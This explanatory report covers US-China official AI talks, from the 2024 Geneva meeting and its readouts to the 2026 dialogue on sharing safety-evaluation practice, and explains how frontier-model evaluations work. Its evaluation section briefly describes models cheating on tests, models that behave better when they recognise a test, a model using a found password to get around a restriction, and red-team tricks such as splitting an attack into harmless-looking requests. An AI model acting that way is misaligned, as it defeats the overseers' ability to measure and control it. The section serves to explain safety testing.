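# US-China Dialogue on AI Safety: Differing Expectations and the Case for Sharing Evaluation Practice

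## What are the official US-China talks on AI, and what is a safety evaluation?

On November 10, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced AI models before their release. This would happen in a new official dialogue on AI, which President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up in September 2026. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They have also agreed to open a direct line to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

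The talks are unusual because the two countries are competing over AI. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A year before his New York speech, Bessent said the two countries would always be rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). In 2026 he added that he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The subject is also delicate because knowing how to test a model for a dangerous ability requires knowing a good deal about the danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues,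 2025) warns that tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to the other side.

Still, an exchange of practices is a fairly modest promise. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Bessent's wording fits coordination. Each side would learn something about how the other tests and would keep running its own tests, and nobody would have to hand over a model.

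Each country has a body that could plausibly take part. The American one is a small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. Its name recently changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and many of its assessments still carry the old initials. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security (especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons), assess adversaries' AI systems, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

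The Chinese body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025 and is China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is a network of several institutions, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. While CAISI's stated job is mainly to test, CnAISDA describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with AI security researchers abroad (quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*).

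### How a safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Governments worry most about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The dangers are mostly extreme risks, meaning risks of mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

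Suppose the fear is that someone with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's computers. The testers first have to define the threat more specifically, because "cyberattacks" is too vague to test. They might define it as an amateur breaking into a network that runs out-of-date software, with help from the model but not from a human expert.

Testers can't try that on a real hospital, so they build tasks to stand in for it. They set up forty offline practice networks, put a known flaw in the software of each, and hide a short string of characters in a file that only an intruder could read. The model has to get in and report the string. This is easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security staff are watching and there is certainly a way in. It is harder in others, because the model works alone, whereas in a real attack a human could step in when it got stuck.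 Success on the tasks is therefore indirect evidence of whether the model could break into a real hospital's network.

Testers then have to bring out the best a model can do, using prompts, tools and repeated attempts. This is called elicitation. A model that gets one question in a chat window will often perform well below its limit. It may do much better with a command line, hacking software and several hours to work. Testers inside a company can also use a version without the training that makes the public model refuse some requests.

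Allowing more attempts can by itself greatly raise a model's measured success rate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, the chance is 5% for one attempt, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. An attacker who can easily try fifty times therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding. Two competent teams could test the same model on the same task, report 5% and 92%, and both be right. A genuine success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that these testers did not bring it out with the tools and effort they used.

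A task counts as solved if the model reports the right string. This scoring can go wrong, because a model may find the string through a mistake in the setup, without breaking into anything. Cheating in evaluations is enough of a problem that CAISI has published a research post on it. If the model solves twelve of the forty tasks without cheating, its score is 30%. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, assuming the forty are a fair sample of such networks.

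The testers compare the score with a threshold, which they should have set before seeing any results. If the threshold is 25%, a score of 30%, give or take 14 percentage points, doesn't settle which side the model is on, and it is sensible to run more tasks or assume the model is above the threshold. Setting the threshold takes judgment, because no calculation can determine how much help to an amateur hacker is too much.

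The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer releases it. If it falls above, the developer can hold it back, limit it to vetted customers, or release it with safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack. Safeguards are much less effective for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies have released strong open-weight models, and the assessments that NIST lists for 2026 include two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

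ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) includes a partly useful comparison with crash-testing cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The dummy stands in for a person, much as the practice network stands in for the hospital. But the federal system for AI models is largely voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Trump administration order also asks companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before their public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

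### Capability, tendency and safeguards

The forty practice networks measure capability, or what the model can do. Measuring tendency, or what the model does without being pushed, takes a different setup. Testers might give the model a routine job such as tidying up a server, leave an administrator's password in a file that it will come across, and watch whether it uses the password to get around a restriction. Heavy elicitation would ruin this test, because it would push the model toward the act that testers are watching for. A model that recognizes the test may also behave better than it would in real use.

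Testing safeguards requires a third approach. Testers take the product as customers will get it, with its refusals and filters switched on, and see whether a determined user can still get forbidden help. They do this largely by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might pose as a security instructor, or split an attack into a dozen requests that each look harmless.

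These tests can give different results for the same model. A model can be very good at hacking, never break into anything uninvited, and still help anyone who words a request cleverly. Such a model would look safe if its developer reported only the tendency test, and alarming if it reported only the capability test. An official who hears that the other country has tested a model would want to know which of these tests it ran and how hard the testers tried.

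### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

Official dialogue, which diplomats also call Track 1, takes place between government representatives. The Geneva meeting was official, and so is the new dialogue. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, takes place between scholars, scientists or former officials. They do not speak for a government, so they can speak more freely but cannot commit a government to anything.

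Americans and Chinese outside government have had much more contact with each other on AI than officials have. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans who publish on AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, have produced joint statements. Some contact is less formal. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, visited the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in October 2026 and briefed its staff.

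After an official meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. A readout is good evidence of what that government wants people to know, but weaker evidence of what happened in the meeting. Someone may have raised a point that the readout omits. A readout can also combine praise for the talks with criticism of the other side. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese readout of the Geneva talks, reports that the two sides held an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views" and that China stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI.

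The two governments use different names for the technology. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. After the Washington summit that month, the White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term, and the US therefore calls the new talks the SI Dialogue. China calls them the AI Dialogue, and the Chinese readout of the November summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". In the American name for the talks, "superintelligence" just means AI, although AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

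### Export controls

The best-known American restrictions are export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company that wants to ship a controlled item generally needs a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users both take very many specialized chips, so limiting chips also limits how many large models a country can build and how widely it can use them. Bucknall and colleagues describe the purpose of the controls as protecting an American advantage in AI.

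The controls restrict trade in chips without ending it. Bessent has been the public face of the AI talks, but when an interviewer asked him in 2026 about approvals for the H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, he said those decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, The Daily Signal reported. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

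### Timeline

- November 2023, near San Francisco: President Joe Biden and Xi take up AI at a summit for the first time and agree that their governments will talk about it.
- May 14, 2024, Geneva: Officials hold the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi agree that humans will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi hold their first summit of the year, and the two governments discuss guardrails for the most powerful models.
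- September 19–20, 2026, New York: Bessent and Chinese officials discuss an AI alert system, which Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security.
- September 25, 2026, Washington: The White House announces the SI Dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit; CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* has both governments confirming the channel the next day.
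- November 19, 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet again, and Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

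## What happened at the Geneva talks of May 2024?

The Geneva meeting grew out of a promise Biden and Xi made at their summit on November 15, 2023, at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. American officials usually call this summit Woodside, and Chinese officials call it San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders agree that advanced systems carry risks and that they should "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks".

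The Chinese version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), was less specific. It lists AI as an area for cooperation, alongside climate change and counternarcotics, and describes the planned talks only as "government talks on AI", with no mention of risk or safety. At the same meeting, Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". The Carnegie Endowment observed that month that the form and substance of the talks were still unclear.

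Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the American interview program Amanpour and Company that he and his Chinese counterpart had "teed up" the proposal for the presidents. Unofficial dialogues may also have helped. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the view that AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's seven results without them, because officials need preparation on such a complicated subject. This is plausible but hard to check.

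### Six months of preparation

Setting up the meeting took half a year. In January 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Bangkok and said afterwards that the AI dialogue could start in the spring (Magnier, *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*). Between then and April, the two sides discussed the agenda several times (Han 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). In April Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised AI with Wang in Beijing, and they agreed to hold the talks (Reuters, carried by TechCentral).

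The White House revealed little of what they had settled. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), which it released the day before the meeting, describes the purpose as an exchange of views on how each government understands the risks of advanced AI and tries to deal with them. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China, and NSC for the National Security Council, which advises the president.)

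American officials also briefed reporters anonymously that day. They told reporters not to expect "deliverables", meaning concrete results such as an agreement, and Han reports that they ruled out a joint statement. One official said the talks would not promote technical collaboration of any kind or cooperation on frontier research. The same official said American technology protection policies, which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation", although Han adds that Washington was open to a channel for discussing them.

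The remaining agenda was fairly narrow. An official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) said the talks would cover risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would let each side state its concerns directly. The Americans planned to object to China's rapid use of AI in its military and security services, which they believed undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

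The officials gave two reasons for the talks. The first was that even competitors could make the world safer by communicating about critical risks, as Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War. The second, according to Han, was that the United States would have more credibility with much of the world on AI safety if it was "seen as engaging seriously" with China, as one official told reporters. Holding the meeting largely achieved this second aim.

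### The delegations

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. With him came officials from these bodies:

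- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state economic planner
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Both governments published the same list of agencies, so attendance is the best-established part of the record. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced with a translation, names all three delegation leaders. The White House named its own two but not Yang. The English version on the Chinese government's website, from CGTN, lists no names or agencies.

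Neither government named any delegates other than the delegation leaders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts. The choice of leaders fits that account, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology and Yang worked on relations with a region. But four of the Chinese agencies deal with technology or the economy at home, and their officials may have known a good deal about AI. The US Commerce Department runs the export controls and also contains NIST, and the published lists don't show which part of the department sent people.

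Neither list includes a defense ministry. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the participants as mid-level officials who could explain their governments' positions but not change them on the spot.

### The two readouts

Both governments published readouts on May 15, the day after the meeting. The American one is a second White House statement under Watson's name. The Chinese one appeared on a social media account of Yang's department. This is how they compare:

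| Topic | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The two sides exchanged perspectives on their approaches to AI safety and risk management | Both sides presented their views of the risks and their governance measures, and recognized that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| "Misuse" of AI | The US raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" | No mention |
| "Restrictions and pressure" | No mention | China stated its stern position on American restrictions and pressure |
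| United Nations | No mention; the US wants to keep building "global consensus" on safe AI | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI |
| Economic development | The US stressed the benefits of AI for sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Both sides described what they are doing to help AI support economic and social development |
| Next steps | The US affirmed the need for open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | Both sides recommitted to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

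Each government published its own complaint but not the other's. There is little reason to doubt that both came up, because American officials had announced theirs the day before and Xi had made China's in person at Woodside.

The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. In discussions of AI safety, the word usually refers to criminals or terrorists using a model to do harm, which is a danger to both countries. The words "including by the PRC" made it an accusation against China. Judging by the briefing, the Americans probably had Chinese military and security uses in mind.

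English-language sources translate the Chinese phrase for China's complaint differently. Geopolitechs has "restrictions and pressure", CGTN has "restrictions and repression", and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has "restrictions and suppression". Because the original phrase is the same, the harsher translations don't indicate that China spoke more harshly at the talks. The readout does not specify which restrictions China meant. RSIS reads the phrase as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls. Those were surely the main target, though Biden had also ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023.

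The two governments were closer on the United Nations than their readouts suggest. In March 2024 the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. The White House's phrases about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and "sustainable development" come from that resolution's title. So the United States was willing to use the UN to build support for principles, but China wanted it to be the main place where countries govern AI. Keaten and Chan point out that this could sideline the United States.

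Economic development was the easiest subject, and the two governments' accounts of it differ mostly in framing. The White House presented the benefits of AI as a point the Americans had made, while the Foreign Ministry described an exchange in which each side reported on its own efforts.

Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, military AI, biological weapons or loss of human control. The White House used the phrase "advanced AI systems" only when recalling the Woodside summit. Neither government mentioned testing or evaluating models, the subject on which Bessent now expects an exchange of practices. It may well have come up in Geneva, since "approaches to AI safety and risk management" could easily cover it.

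### What people said later about the meeting

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended, who said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls.

The Chinese readout partly supports this account. It confirms in one sentence that China protested against the restrictions, but it doesn't show how much of the meeting the protest took up. The article tells the story from the American side, but doesn't identify the four attendees or their nationality. Their high hopes seem inconsistent with the previous day's briefing, when officials told everyone to expect nothing. Both could be true, since governments often lower public expectations for meetings they care about.

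China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds, without giving a source, that the Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits and proposed joint research and development projects. If this is right, China asked for the two things that American officials had publicly ruled out a day earlier.

Sullivan (2026) gives a slightly more favorable account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but writes that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, though he doesn't list them. He was arguing for new talks, which gave him a reason to find something useful in the old ones. Still, his account is compatible with that of the four attendees, since Chinese officials could have agreed that some risks deserved attention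 while dismissing the idea of AI escaping human control.

The Geneva meeting probably did not focus on military applications of AI, although Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* later said it did. Neither delegation listed any defense officials, and neither readout mentions the military. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar whom Han interviewed before the meeting, did not expect much discussion of military uses.

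Without minutes, outsiders can't tell how the time was divided, how either side answered the other's complaints, whether the Americans explained how they test models, or whether anyone proposed a date for a second meeting. The last two questions matter most for judging the new dialogue. If the Americans offered to discuss testing in 2024 and China declined, China's position has since changed a lot, but if nobody offered, the 2026 plan is new for both sides.

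### No second round

The Geneva talks were a success by the standard American officials had set in advance, because the two sides met and exchanged views, but a disappointment by any more demanding one. Singer writes that the talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress", and Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no material outcome.

A second meeting looked likely for a few weeks. On June 6, 2024, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States was interested in continuing. One possible topic, according to China-US Focus, was how each government was aligning frontier systems with human values. But no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety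 that ended only with the Beijing summit of May 2026.

It is unclear which government let the dialogue lapse under Biden, but Sullivan has given one side's account of why it did not resume under Trump. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to pick it up and that they "didn't seem particularly interested", because their view of AI was much more laissez-faire.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

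Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI after Geneva. When they met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024) reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The two governments had never said this together.

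The Lima statement states a principle but provides no way to check compliance. It is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times article describes an agreement between the two countries to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that term includes much more than the final decision, such as the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders. The Lima statement would allow AI in all of those, provided that a human decides whether to fire.

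Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields, and he saw the statement as a place to start.

Even that was hard to get because China had been avoiding nuclear talks generally. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that a senior State Department official testified the day after the Geneva meeting that China had declined to follow up on a November 2023 arms control meeting. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had also recently refused to sign a text from a Seoul conference ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan later said China was also reluctant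 because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Moscow and Beijing.

There is limited evidence that the Geneva talks led to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, though both concerned AI and came within six months of each other. Aisafetychina writes that the May 2024 dialogue "produced an agreement later". The White House readout from Lima offers some support for this. Its paragraph on AI opens with "building on a candid and constructive dialogue", which presumably means Geneva, and the nuclear sentence comes next. But the paragraph ties the dialogue to a general commitment to address AI risks, and it also credits the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions.

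The chronology suggests that the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons did not originate in Geneva. Sullivan was publicly seeking a global accord on the issue by June 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Washington Times (2024) recalls rumors before the Woodside summit that Biden would announce a deal with China on AI in weapons, including nuclear warheads. Sullivan wrote in 2026 that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by the Woodside summit, at least six months before the Geneva talks.

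There is also no evidence that the delegations discussed it. American officials declined to say beforehand whether nuclear weapons would be a priority, and *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) listed AI's role in nuclear arsenals among the subjects probably off the agenda. Dawn's report from Lima describes the Geneva talks as "not believed to have touched on" nuclear decision-making. A week after Geneva, RSIS was still proposing human control of nuclear weapons as a topic for future meetings.

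When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left his listeners to "fill in the gaps". He didn't mention Geneva. The Lima statement most likely came from a separate, older negotiation. Geneva may have helped by getting officials used to discussing AI with each other, but the two governments could probably have agreed on the statement without it.

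## Why might the two governments have expected different conversations?

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies AI governance in China, wrote on the eve of the May 2026 Beijing summit that the Geneva talks went wrong because "the two sides expected to have different conversations about AI". He wrote that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls".

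Singer names no source for this account, which takes up two sentences of an article arguing for a new dialogue about testing. Other evidence supports much of the account, but not all of it.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that the two sides wanted different things. China complained about American restrictions, according to both the Chinese readout and the four attendees cited by the Los Angeles Times. An American official told reporters beforehand to expect "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", according to Radio Free Asia. The Washington Post quotes a senior official who said the Americans were "focused on how both sides define risk and safety".

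Singer's description of the delegations is too simple, since the Chinese one also included officials from technical ministries. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, similarly says in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. He says this limited what the talks could accomplish. The Decoder says Doshi led the negotiations, but the White House named others as heads of the delegation, so he may have led the preparations and not the meeting.

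The two governments wanted different conversations, but "expected" is less accurate, because each probably knew what the other wanted. By the time of the meeting they had discussed the agenda several times, and each had already stated its position on export controls, so neither can have been very surprised by what the other raised.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also call the Geneva meeting a mismatch, in which talk "veered into political and trade concerns". Their account adds little, because they give no source and may be repeating Singer, who published two months earlier and whose work they cite elsewhere in the article.

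Better support comes from the newsletter Geopolitechs, which covered the dialogue soon after the meeting, two years before Singer's article. It concluded that China saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much like talks on climate change, and treated AI safety as secondary, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about AI risks. Its author relied on the published lists of delegates, not inside knowledge, but had taken part in several expert discussions on AI governance.

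The Japan Times (2024) partly contradicts the other accounts. It reports that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, and that both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmares "like a computer-triggered nuclear war". That example may be the reporter's own, but if nuclear war did come up, the agenda was wider than the reports from before the meeting and from Lima suggest. Either way, seven hours was long enough to discuss both extreme risks and export controls.

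The mismatch was probably real, but less complete than Singer's summary implies. The known accounts come from Americans or from people whose nationality is unknown, and a Chinese participant might describe the day quite differently. Different priorities and China's weaker position in the AI race seem to explain most of the mismatch. The choice of ministries looks more like a result than a cause, and vocabulary probably played a small part.

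### What each government wants

The Biden administration wanted to discuss AI safety separately from its trade disputes with China. In February 2024 Seth Center, who later led the American delegation with Chhabra, said that AI safety and risk "truly needs to be a global conversation". Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024) reports his view that the conversation could include China even while sanctions continued.

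The Trump administration has put more weight on winning. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls for faster innovation, more data centers, and government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. It also proposes to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the plan favors open-weight models because of their "geostrategic value".

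Later American policy has focused on who can access the strongest models. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to restrict foreign access to two of them. It has since lifted the restriction on one, Fable 5, but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Bessent gave a similar reason for talking to China in May 2026. According to Semafor, he wanted best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

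China's stated aims are broader and mostly concern who makes the rules for AI and who benefits from it. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported an international institution under the United Nations to govern AI. It also called for countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology, and insisted that "no country should be left behind". China pursued similar aims in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, when it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on to establish the organization in Shanghai, according to Quartz (2026), which describes it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 members.

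China still holds this position now that it has its own dialogue with Washington. In September 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the bilateral talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo welcomed the talks but said China wanted the UN to remain the main channel. He said the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

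China's aims do include safety testing. The 2023 initiative proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers risks from harmful content to AI that escapes human control. So a conversation about testing would have fit China's published policy in May 2024, even though China wanted to discuss other things more.

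### Different priorities

Two weeks after Geneva, the Chinese scholars Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu argued in *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024) that the United States attaches great importance to AI in military affairs and cybersecurity, while China cares more about economic and social development and is cautious about military use. Both work at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which also takes part in unofficial dialogues with Americans.

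They also think the two countries worry about different risks. For the United States, they cite a national advisory committee's list, which includes misuse, economic disruption, interference in democracy and uncontrollable weapons. For China, they stress national security and social stability, which AI could threaten through information warfare, data leaks and the spread of false or harmful information.

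The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and its contrast between a military America and a peaceful China flatters China. The American delegation went to Geneva planning to object to how fast the Chinese military was adopting AI. But the article's point about development matches what experts told Geopolitechs in private. The Americans in those discussions mostly asked whether China took "existential risks" seriously, by which they meant AI that helps make or control weapons of mass destruction. Most of the Chinese were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would go.

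Some of the Chinese experts also thought China was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies had made voluntary commitments and Congress had passed no AI law. A Chinese official with this view would have seen little need for Americans to explain AI safety.

Different priorities explain why each government published the complaint it did after Geneva, and why China brought up the UN and economic development at a meeting the Americans had planned around risk. These priorities don't explain why Chinese officials would dismiss worries about runaway AI as academic, because China had already accepted those worries in writing. In November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from an AI safety summit in Britain,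 which refers to substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

Chinese experts had gone further. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements on advanced AI from officials, leading scientists and company experts in both countries. To find Chinese statements, they searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), then for related terms this led them to, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They found experts in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". China's national standards committee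 told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves.

Wasil and Durgin found differences too. Chinese sources often discussed AI that produces politically forbidden content, such as text inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and the standards committee wanted providers to suspend users who repeatedly request such content. China also emphasized equal access to AI much more. American sources focused more on developing the science of AI safety and setting international standards with like-minded countries.

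The comparison is useful mainly as a record of opinion in 2024. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, they could show that such concern existed in both countries but not how common it was. They describe the Chinese scholars who worried about existential risk as an influential minority. Their sources also don't show what the Foreign Ministry thought. Many Chinese scientists may well have wanted the conversation the Americans had planned, while the Chinese diplomats in Geneva did not.

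A similar gap exists among Americans. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel reports asking seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but they disagreed about the chances of progress. The former officials rated only two topics as more likely than not to lead to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Thirteen people from one person's contacts and referrals are too few to prove much, but the poll suggests that profession may affect what people expect from these talks about as much as nationality does.

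Chinese and American priorities have moved closer since 2024, at least among experts. According to aisafetychina's summary, Sun's May 2026 proposals include jointly assessing the risks of losing control over AI agents and of terrorist misuse. He wants more detailed rules to support the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. But he also proposes cooperation on employment, climate change and public health, so his ideal agenda is still much wider than an American one would be. In October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, still cited differences in how the two countries perceive risk, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

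### Different ministries in charge

The Department of Arms Control in China's Foreign Ministry handles negotiations on global AI governance and could have led the delegation to Geneva, but Beijing chose the department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs cites this choice as the main sign that China saw the meeting as a matter of relations with Washington.

China's choice of lead department would have affected the conversation. A department that manages relations with the United States keeps track of disputes between the two countries, and export controls were one of the biggest. Its officials would have had no particular reason to know how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Specialists from the two sides might have had more to discuss if one of China's technical agencies had led.

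But this explanation leaves out why Beijing chose that department. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that a key Chinese motive for joining international discussions of AI was to gain insight and influence, and that another was to show that China was a responsible power, willing to lead. Diplomats are well suited to both. If Zhao is right, China picked a delegation to suit its aims, and a different lead agency would probably have arrived with similar instructions. The protest over export controls didn't depend on who led the delegation, because Xi had made the same protest at Woodside.

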